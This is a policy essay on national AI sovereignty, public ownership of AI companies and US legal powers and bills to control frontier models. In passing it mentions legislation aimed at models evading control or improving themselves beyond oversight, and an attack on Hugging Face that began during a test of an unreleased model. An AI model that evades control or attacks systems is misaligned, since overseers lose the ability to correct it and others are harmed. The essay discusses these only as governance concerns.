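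Switzerland spent much less. Its two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus in September 2025, with about CHF 20 million in funding and time on a publicly owned supercomputer. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and published the weights, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the data. Its larger version performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024 and was never close to the frontier. However, no foreign government can withdraw Apertus, and Swiss researchers know how to train another model like it.

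India has committed about 100 billion rupees (US$1.14 billion) to its IndiaAI Mission, according to *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025). The programme combines public compute with models from private companies such as Sarvam AI, and supports a translation service for India's many languages. Singh and Sengupta judge India fairly strong in data and compute but weaker in models. They also warn that India has no coordinated way to manage updates, so a model that starts under Indian control could gradually become dependent on foreign services.

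Indian founders disagreed about what to do after the June cut-off. Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, who would profit from a national programme, said that countries needed AI they could use and improve within their own perimeters. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, also wanted independence, but told Indian organisations to use smaller open models, including Chinese ones. He opposed spending tens of billions of dollars in public money on the latest kind of model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026). If Vembu is roughly right about the cost, the whole Indian programme would pay for only a small part of one attempt to catch up.

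The three countries have gained a fallback, staff who understand the technology, and better service for languages that large companies neglect, but no say in how frontier models develop. These are reasonable aims, but they support a modest domestic programme, not a national attempt to reach the frontier.

### How much independence to buy

Singh and Sengupta model this choice mathematically. A government divides a budget among data, compute, models and "norms", meaning local languages and values. Each extra rupee adds less than the last. Data and compute spending also reinforce each other, because the formula includes a bonus for control over AI models that depends on the product of the two, so a country with excellent data and almost no chips gets hardly any bonus.

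The government also chooses a level of openness, O, between 0 (complete isolation) and 1 (full participation in foreign projects and services). It tries to maximise

W = αS + (1 − α)g ln(1 + kO) − λpO

Here S is the country's sovereignty score and α is how much the government values sovereignty compared with openness. The constants g and k set the benefits of openness, p is the exposure that each unit of openness brings, and λ is how much the government minds that exposure. Setting the marginal benefit of openness equal to its marginal cost gives the best level, as long as the answer lies between 0 and 1:

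O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

Suppose (1 − α)g is 0.5, k is 4 and λp is 0.5. The best level of openness is then 0.75. If an event like the June order makes the government twice as worried, so that λp rises to 1, the best level falls to 0.25. A moderate increase in worry can therefore justify a much less open policy.

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The equations also leave out the main reason for building a national model, which is that a country with a good one would suffer less if foreigners cut it off. In the equations, exposure does the same harm however much the country has built. If domestic capacity reduced that harm, a government might spend more at home and also trade more freely.

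### The case against strong sovereignty

Frazier fears that strong sovereignty will lead governments to put military interests ahead of the public's needs. Governments that regard AI as a security asset tend to direct work to institutions with security clearances, and the price of chips and data centres favours large companies with defence connections. Military projects then attract money and talent that could have gone to medicine, climate science or reducing poverty. Researchers in separate national laboratories also repeat each other's work. Open models lose support, although they let people with little money adapt AI to local needs. Each country's precautions may also alarm its rivals and encourage an arms race.

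The smaller programmes are poor examples of this danger. The Swiss researchers published nearly everything, and India is paying for translation. Frazier's argument applies better to the great powers, and better to countries trying to reach the frontier than to those that want a fallback. The objection about duplication is harder to answer, because building several national models that all trail the leaders uses up scarce chips and specialists. But a fallback has to duplicate some of what it might replace, as a hospital's backup generator does.

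One of Frazier's two proposed remedies is for governments to put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, perhaps 5%, into independent endowments for public uses such as health care and education. A country could do this alone and keep all its domestic capacity, so the endowments would address the complaint about neglected public uses without any loss of sovereignty. They would do little to reduce duplication.

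The more ambitious remedy is a set of access agreements among allies. Sharing would be the default, and governments would have to justify withholding a technology. Countries that accepted more inspections and transparency would get access to more advanced systems. This would be a form of weak sovereignty, and the June order shows how fragile that can be. In early 2025, an American rule on chip exports, since withdrawn, put Britain, France and Germany in its most trusted group of countries, but the June order covered their citizens along with all other foreigners.

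Allies might trust each other more if none of them could cut off the others' access. In a joint project like Airbus, each government would pay part of the cost and have a vote, but the host country's police could still enter the building and its courts could still give the staff orders. To protect themselves, the other members would each need a copy of the weights and enough chips to run the model.

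Giving each member country its own copy of the model would solve the problem of dependence but make the model harder to control. If it turned out to be dangerous, every member would have to switch off its own copy, and a thief would have several places to steal one from. A model kept at a single guarded site is easier to shut down and protect, but every other country then depends on the host.

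## Public ownership and a public share of the gains

A government can tax and regulate the AI developers in its territory without owning any part of them. Some people want the public to own a part anyway, because the public helped make what the companies sell. Language models learned from text that hundreds of millions of people wrote, and they build on decades of university research, much of which taxpayers funded.

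In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, the American senator Bernie Sanders calls this material "our collective intelligence" and notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described it in similar terms. Sanders argues that the public should share in the wealth a public resource generates. He compares human knowledge to the oil that pays for public funds in Norway and Alaska.

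### From contribution to ownership

Sanders is right about where the models came from, but the comparison with oil is weak. Alaska owned the oil at Prudhoe Bay before any company drilled for it, and every barrel a company sells is gone for good. Authors and publishers, not the state, owned most of the writing that went into the models, and they still have it after the models are trained.

Katherine Mangu-Ward, the editor of Reason magazine, objects in *No One Can Control the Future* that "influence does not create ownership" and that using something does not put the user in debt. Everybody works in a world full of earlier inventions, and a novelist who learned her craft from library books does not owe the library half her royalties.

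Sanders could answer that somebody paid for the library's books, whereas he accuses AI companies of taking people's work without permission or payment. Where that is true, the companies owe money to particular authors, and licence fees or damages would settle the debt. Giving shares to the US Treasury would not settle it, because an American who has never published anything would benefit as much as a novelist, and a Kenyan journalist would get nothing.

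A better reply is to drop the idea of a debt. Nobody can work out how much each sentence contributed to a model, but legislatures tax company profits every year without any such calculation. Mangu-Ward also rejects this kind of claim, denying that public roads and schools give the government a right to a company's profits. Taken literally, her argument would rule out most business taxes, which few people would accept.

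This reply supports giving the public a share of the income, but it is not a reason for the public to take its share in company stock, or for the stock to carry votes. To justify the votes, Sanders needs the separate argument that elected governments should outrank company boards.

The contribution argument is strongest when the state supplies something identifiable and bargains for a return. Kalash cites reports that India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI after supporting it with public computing. A company can weigh these terms before accepting the help, but it cannot refuse a levy imposed years later.

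### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a state owns. The Act's levy would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. This is wider than the contribution argument can justify, because manufacturing chips does not use people's writing as training data. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split them off, so Google would have to separate its AI from its search advertising.

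Companies would pay the levy in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then hold half, and every existing owner's percentage would halve. The rule covers each class of share, so if a founder held shares with ten votes each, the Treasury would get an equal number of those. Whenever the company later issued shares, including to its staff, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury. A company that underpaid would owe enough extra shares to raise the public holding to 60%.

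A new seven-member body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would vote the shares and place as many directors on each board as the holding allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists provided by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Their directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the other shareholders. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

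With half the votes, the state could block any proposal that came before the board or the shareholders, but it could not pass one alone. Its directors would also see inside information. The state still would not control the company, because managers make many decisions themselves. A training run might never come to a vote unless the company's own rules required one.

Another clause, which bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate how rival companies compete, could defeat part of the bill's purpose. Sanders says that Americans must be able to slow AI down, but if the public directors at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all voted to delay similar models, a court might find that they had broken this rule.

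*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that a yearly payout of 5% could give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of about 340 million Americans. But a fund that holds only shares has no cash to pay out unless the companies pay dividends or the fund sells shares or borrows. OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*, so it had no profits to share.

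Under the bill, no payout can require the fund to sell its shares. The LPE Project, which publishes left-leaning legal scholarship, defends the levy and suggests selling some shares regularly, arguing that such a large holding would keep its influence. But if sales reduced its votes to 49%, the commission could no longer block a proposal that all the other shareholders supported.

In June, Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January. A new version would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

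### Smaller stakes and citizens' funds

OpenAI had proposed something milder in April. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes a Public Wealth Fund among ideas that the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory". According to the passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could invest both in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open where the initial money would come from. The passage does not mention votes for citizens.

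Altman has separately suggested taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own half of each company after about 27 years. A small annual tax can eventually give the fund about as large a stake as Sanders's one-time levy would.

By July, Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give the government 5% of its shares, according to a Financial Times report that Moon (2026) summarises in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. OpenAI's share would have been worth about $42.6 billion. The Fulcrum puts the total at around $800 billion if Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta did the same. Paying out 5% of that sum would give each American less than $120. The talks were at an early stage, and Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*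 reports that any deal would probably need an act of Congress.

President Trump welcomed the idea and said the public would become "a partner". His administration already had stakes in 41 companies by December, according to an analysis by the free-market Cato Institute cited in the CBS News article *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each. It paid the total of about $8.9 billion with money it had already promised Intel in grants.

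The stake's value later rose as high as $61 billion, then fell to roughly $41 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The government did worse when it rescued General Motors during the financial crisis, losing about $10 billion of the nearly $50 billion it put in, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

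### Money without a say, and a say without money

The size of a government's stake in an AI company is a poor guide to its control over the company. Suppose a company has one billion shares, each worth $100 and paying a dividend of $2 a year. A government that owns 10% of the company in non-voting shares has a stake worth $10 billion and receives $200 million a year, but it has no vote on whether the company sells a copy of its best model's weights to a foreign buyer.

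Suppose the government instead holds a single golden share. The share pays nothing, but the company's charter forbids transferring weights abroad without the holder's written consent, so the government can stop the sale.

The Intel stake is close to the first case. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat or right to information, and would vote with the board, with limited exceptions. U.S. Steel is closer to the second. As part of its takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel in 2025, it issued one special share, known as a golden share, that lets the government appoint an independent director and block certain decisions, such as cuts to promised investment, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The usefulness of a golden share depends on which decisions it covers, and one for an AI company would need to cover decisions such as model releases and transfers of weights.

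Who holds the share also matters. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* reports that the veto belongs to Trump himself, or his representative, while he is president, and passes to federal agencies only afterwards. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) told the company that he held the share and named a Commerce Department official to use its powers. Such an arrangement gives the state a veto but gives Congress no part in using it.

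### Building AI in public hands

A government can also build AI itself. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper by Sitaraman and Pascal for Vanderbilt University, proposed that the United States build public data centres, train its own models on them and hire the necessary experts instead of relying on contractors. Public systems would exist beside private ones, which the government would regulate rather like public utilities.

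Public systems would give the state control over its own models, but it would still need regulation to block anyone else's. Building models would also make officials better able to judge what a company is selling them and whether its safety claims are plausible, which owning shares in Intel does not do.

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), data scientist Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier propose something similar, which they call an AI public option. They want a public model good enough that private companies must match it to win customers, and they would raise money separately, for example through a tax on data centres' energy use. Their example is Switzerland's Apertus, which can set a standard for respecting copyright but puts little pressure on companies whose customers want the most capable model.

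Two months later, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the same writers, Schneier and Sanders, proposed full public ownership of both companies if investors abandon them. The government would turn the companies' research arms into national laboratories under congressional oversight, and local or regional utilities would run the computing. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would earn civil service pay.

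This would give the state control, but the best researchers might leave, since Google could offer them far more. Taxpayers would also take on the losses, which for OpenAI are about $28 billion a year at its first-quarter rate. That is a seventh of the $200 billion research budget that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages. They could answer that a public laboratory would lose less because it would drop out of the race and train fewer models. But their plan does not apply if the companies succeed, which is when private control of AI would matter most.

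| Proposal or precedent | Income | Information | Veto | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 5% of the fund's value a year, if it can raise the cash | Through its directors | Over board and shareholder decisions, with half the votes | No |
| OpenAI's wealth fund | Returns for citizens | None proposed | None proposed | No |
| 5% of each company | Dividends and any rise in value | Not settled | Not from 5% of the votes alone | No |
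| Intel stake | Dividends and any rise in value | No special rights | No | No |
| U.S. Steel golden share | Not its purpose | Through one director | Over listed decisions | No |
| Public option | Fees, if it charges them | About its own systems | Not over private companies | Over its own systems |
| Nationalisation after a collapse | Profits or losses | Full | Yes | Yes |

### Owner, customer and regulator

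A government that owns part of an AI company may also buy the company's models and decide whether the company can release them. The government gains when the share price rises, and a strict safety rule could make the price fall. It also has a reason to buy from its own company even when a competitor is better. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that this is like giving a referee a personal stake in the teams.

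Sanders and Schneier give the example of Nvidia. If its value doubled from $5 trillion, the public's stake would double in value too, so the fund's managers would favour chip sales abroad as eagerly as any private investor. They also point to Norway, where public ownership of oil shares does not seem to have made the oil companies greener. Norway's fund does refuse to hold tobacco companies and many coal companies on ethical grounds. But those were small parts of a very broad portfolio, and a fund made up entirely of AI shares would give up far more money by acting on such principles.

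The talks over OpenAI show how the government's roles as owner and regulator can conflict. The proposal for a 5% stake became public in July, just after the government had held up the release of GPT-5.6. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) treats the offer as a payment to avoid political attack, though it did not begin that way, since Altman first pitched the idea in 2025, well before the dispute over the model. Even so, officials negotiating for part of a company are badly placed to judge its products. In December, Trump was reported to be considering a public stake in Nvidia, in which he personally holds shares worth tens of millions of dollars. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments.

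Kalash proposes several firewalls. A separate fund, rather than a ministry that regulates or buys AI, would hold the shares. The state would cap or suspend its voting rights, and would either take no board seats or give them to independent people with a narrow financial brief. Public contracts would stay open to competitors, and part-owned companies would get no exemption from competition law, liability or safety rules.

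These measures reduce the conflict largely by removing the state's say in company decisions. If Congress added them to the Sanders bill, the public would still receive payments but would lose its veto. As written, the bill keeps the public's votes but bars the commissioners who cast them from holding AI shares and from working for AI companies for five years after they leave. These restrictions guard against personal enrichment, but the commission would still manage a fund whose payouts depended on AI share prices. A government that wants both money and control can avoid much of this conflict by collecting the money through a passive fund or a tax and exercising control through statutes.

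Even with a firewall, voters would have a financial interest in the senator's $7 trillion fund. If a safety rule cut the fund's value by a fifth, the annual payment would fall by about $200 a person, or $800 for a family of four, and voters would complain to politicians. Ordinary taxes create a weaker version of the same problem, since a government that taxes data centres' electricity collects more revenue when they use more power. Spreading the fund's money across the whole economy, as OpenAI suggests, would make each citizen's payment depend less on any one decision about AI.

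## The legal powers a government can use

A government needs legal powers to tell AI companies what to do, whether or not it owns shares in them. Some powers bind officials as well as companies, while others let officials decide each case as they like. For example, a city controls a restaurant owner by law when a health inspector finds rats and closes the restaurant, showing her which rule she broke and where she can appeal. If the mayor instead suggests that she close for a while, and she agrees because her permit is due for renewal, he is controlling her by official discretion.

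Every government needs some discretion. A health inspector, for example, has to judge whether a kitchen is dirty enough to close, but someone else can check her judgement against a rule.

### Five tests of lawful control

Published criteria let a developer learn, before it spends heavily on training, what would make officials stop a release. Stated reasons let outsiders check whether the officials applied those criteria or had another motive. A time limit forces officials to justify a restriction again or drop it. An appeal lets someone who did not make the decision review it. If the power is set out in statute, elected legislators have agreed to it and can take it away.

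A measure can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, Congress can grant a power but exempt it from court review, and an agency can publish excellent criteria that Congress never authorised. The tests also allow secrecy and speed. Officials can announce a rule that no model may help an amateur make nerve gas, but keep secret the questions they use to check models. In an emergency, they can act first and hold the hearing a few days later.

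### What a president may do without Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so. Lawyers still use the three categories that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion.

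A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, because he has Congress's authority as well as his own. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where whether he has the power may depend on circumstances. His power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. Jackson placed Truman's seizure in this last category, because Congress had provided other ways to deal with such strikes and had declined to allow such seizures.

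If Congress passed a licensing law for AI, a president who refused a licence under its terms would have the strongest legal authority. If he ordered every developer to seek his permission without a statute behind him, his authority would be uncertain at best. If Congress had set one procedure for stopping dangerous models and he used a different one, his authority would be about as weak as Truman's was when he seized the steel mills in 1952. Presidents therefore prefer to find an existing statute and read it broadly.

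### Five powers and their limits

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and make companies fill defence orders before other orders. An army short of computing capacity could use it to get space in a data centre ahead of other customers. The act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used that power in 2023 to make developers report safety test results, but Trump rescinded the requirement within hours of returning to office (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*).

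It is much less clear that the act can force a company to change its product, as Hegseth threatened to do with Claude in February. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were terms of sale and that it had no unrestricted Claude to sell. The act also has no procedure for stopping the release of an unsafe model. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them.

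Export controls can stop a release, at least abroad. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology to another country. Its regulations also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so they can restrict what a laboratory shares with its own foreign staff. Congress exempted these decisions from most of the usual rules on agency procedure and court review, so the department can act quickly and its decisions are hard to challenge.

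But the statute is about foreigners and foreign countries, so it gives the department no obvious power to stop an American company from training a model at home or selling it to Americans. The regulations also exclude most software and information that is already public, which makes them a poor tool against weights that anyone can download. The department can adapt its rules quickly, though. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the department issued a rule against Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres.

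The government can use procurement to set terms for the companies that sell to it, and a buyer as large as the Pentagon can influence a whole industry. A company can avoid the terms by declining the sale. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the government generally may not end a contractor's work in retaliation for the contractor's speech. Two courts applied this limit differently to Anthropic's supply-chain designation.

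Officials can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which does not include a private company's model weights. Congress has made exceptions for nuclear weapons, where secrecy rules cover anyone's work, and for patent applications, which the government can keep secret under a 1951 law. A developer can avoid the 1951 law by not applying for a patent. In AI policy, classification is mainly useful for keeping the government's own rules and test results secret.

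The government can also take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Secret weights would probably count as property, since the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can. However, the duty to pay does not itself authorise a president to take property, so he would still need a statute. At the valuation behind the proposed 5% stake, taking all of OpenAI would cost about $852 billion, roughly the Pentagon's budget for 2025. Regulation would cost the government far less, because courts seldom order compensation for restricting the sale of a product, especially for a short time.

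### Free speech

American courts are suspicious of any law that requires a licence to speak, because it can stop speech in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's procedure for censoring films. It held that a censor must decide quickly, allow a prompt court ruling and bear the burden of proof. Other rulings require licensing laws to set definite standards. If releasing an AI model counts as speech, a law that licensed models without criteria or a right of appeal might therefore be unconstitutional.

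US courts have not settled how far the constitutional right to free speech protects the publication of software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued over a rule that required an export licence to publish encryption software. An appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rule before the rehearing took place. Later courts have agreed that computer code can express ideas but have allowed limits aimed at what the code does when it runs.

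Model weights seem to have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than Bernstein's program, because nobody can read a trillion numbers for their ideas. A developer has a better claim to protection for its choices about what a model tells people. The government could therefore defend a rule against models that break into hospital networks much more easily than a rule against models that criticise the president.

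Loesel, who opposes licensing, expects safety requirements to lead to political demands. An administration might first ask for proof that a model will not help build a cyber weapon, and later ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Courts would probably strike down the second demand if an official wrote it into a regulation. But if the official made it by telephone, it might never reach a court, because a company waiting for permission to launch could find it cheaper to change the model's answers than to sue.

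### How an export rule withdrew a product at home

The directive of 12 June barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Americans also lost access to both models until 1 July. A service with millions of customers does not normally know their nationalities, so Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this was the aim. It cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to hold the models back, without success. The official also said that Fable should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

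If Transformer is right, the directive is hard to place in Jackson's categories. Congress had authorized orders to keep dangerous technology from foreigners, but not orders whose real purpose was to stop Americans from using an American product. It was also unclear whether giving people access to a closed model counted as exporting it, because users receive its answers but never its weights, and the Commerce Department had long advised that using software over the internet is not an export. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law unclear. The department lifted the controls before any court ruled on these points.

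OpenAI received a request rather than an order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said that officials had asked for the limited start. Altman called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the GPT-5.6 delay showed the government had not simply singled out Anthropic.

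A government needs no statute to make a request, and the company receiving it has no order to appeal. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models, after the same competitor lost its federal business in February.

### A framework that the public cannot read

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed a gentler order, executive order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It instructed several agencies to create a secret test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and their developers may then give the government access to them for up to 30 days.

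Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order refers to 30 days before a model's release to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. Most descriptions of the order instead mention 30 days before public release. The order does not define these partners or limit how long they may have exclusive access to a model, so a model could be withheld from the public indefinitely.

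An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Trump rejected it because he feared it would hold back innovation. The Brennan Center doubts that officials and a developer could find a serious flaw, agree on a fix and apply it in 30 days, and the order does not say what happens if they fail. One of the agencies responsible for the tests, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had lost a third of its staff.

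The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress calls the June directive a stark contradiction of this promise. Politically it was, but the Commerce Department could use its export powers without breaching the order, because the disclaimer covers only that section and a later clause preserves every department's existing legal powers. Another clause says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so Anthropic could not have sued over the broken promise anyway.

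The administration reportedly finished the review framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It has no evidence that this happened, but the public would have no way of finding out while the framework is secret.

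### The September Accord

In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has since given the companies until 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors. According to Reuters, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards.

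The table applies the five tests to the measures of 2026.

| Measure | Published criteria | Public reasons | Time limit | Appeal | Basis in statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive of 12 June | No | No | None announced | Very limited | Probably the 2018 export law, if it reaches that far |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | No | No | None announced | Nothing to appeal against | None cited |
| Framework under order 14409 | No | None required by the order | 30 days for the government, none for partners | No enforceable rights | None cited |
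| September Accord | Minimum standards due on 31 January | It blocks no model | Deadlines for companies only | It blocks no model | None; it is voluntary |

The directive had the firmest legal basis of the four and did the most damage, so a statute is not enough by itself. Congress wrote the export law to keep technology from foreign rivals, and let officials act quickly and in secret for that purpose. Speed and secrecy are much harder to defend when officials use the law to decide what Americans may buy.

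### Three bills before Congress

Congress could replace these improvised arrangements with a law written for AI. By early December 2026 it had three serious proposals. Representative Lori Trahan is revising her FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July with a Republican, Jay Obernolte. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes from two Democratic representatives, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

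Much of the table follows Hashim and colleagues' comparison. The details of orders and appeals under the FRONTIER Act come from the July version. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that version.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Licensed private bodies assess; the commerce secretary can block | Private bodies assess; a new Commerce Department regulator approves | Government evaluators test; the commerce secretary can block |
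| What triggers review | Very large developers face continuing assessment; an imminent catastrophic risk allows an order | A plan to release an advanced model | A plan to use a model, even only inside the company |
| Release or development | Both, in an emergency | Release | Both |
| Appeal | A fast hearing, then federal court | Ordinary court review, unless the bill limits it | Sponsors promise due process |
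| Starting date | Main rules due within 180 days | Hashim and colleagues give none | Emergency powers almost at once, most other rules after 18 months |
| Stricter state laws | Survive under the November revision | Survive | Survive |

The MONITOR Act is the only full licensing system, because a developer must wait for approval before releasing a model, however long the regulator takes. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can go ahead unless the secretary intervenes, so a model can be released before a slow regulator has acted. A voter who worries most about catastrophe has more reason to prefer the MONITOR Act's default, and one who worries most about officials delaying useful products has more reason to prefer the FRONTIER Act's.

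The July version of the FRONTIER Act did best on the five tests. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm counts only if the model contributes by helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Each order would state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would get a copy. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing.

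The June shutdown lasted less than three weeks, and it could have lasted as long under these rules. But the secretary would have had to explain in writing how Fable 5 threatened a disaster on that scale. The definition counts help with weapons only if that help is not otherwise publicly available. Anthropic's complaint that other public models could find the same software flaws would have been a legal defence that a judge could have tested.

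The July bill also makes its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the final law kept this clause, a president who used export controls for that purpose would be acting against Congress, the situation in which Jackson thought presidential power was weakest. An administration could still try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason for the restriction, such as keeping technology from China.

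Its weakness is the range of models it covers. The July version applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and lets officials raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the law will not cover them, and only Congress will be able to change that.

The SAFE AI Act would intervene most in how AI is developed. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers are meant to address the fear that AI will improve itself faster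 than anyone can check. But there is no agreed measure of how fast capabilities grow, so officials would have a lot of discretion.

The 18-month delay is a more practical problem. If the act became law in March 2027, most of its rules would not take effect until September 2028.

A narrower bill shows how easily a statute can fail to cover the incidents it is meant for. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order that the most powerful AI systems be slowed or shut down. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured tests. The attack began inside a test, with an unreleased model.

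### State laws and the chances of passage

For most of 2026, federal proposals offered companies protection from state laws in exchange for national rules. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called one draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. The July FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. A Senate draft in September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state laws much as the Great American AI Act did (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

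A federal law that overrides state law would displace laws that states have already passed. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. A federal minimum would let states experiment with stricter rules and keep some protection in place if a future president stops enforcing the federal law. Developers would have to follow several sets of rules, though many would follow the strictest one everywhere.

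All three lapse in January, like the Sanders bill, and new versions would face the same risk of a veto. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats will need either many Republican votes or Trump's signature. AP reports that he has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

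### The case against licensing

Loesel's main argument draws on China's recent history. In 2022 China began to make internet platforms register their algorithms, and in 2023 it required security assessments for public chatbots. Regulators then began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics as well as its safety, which turned registration into licensing without any announcement. Loesel expects any American checkpoint to expand similarly, because each administration inherits the powers of the last and can add its own conditions.

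A company that cannot earn money from a model until an official approves it has a strong reason to please that official, in a democracy as well as a dictatorship. China is an imperfect guide to the United States, because its courts do not restrain the ruling party, whereas American courts sometimes restrain presidents.

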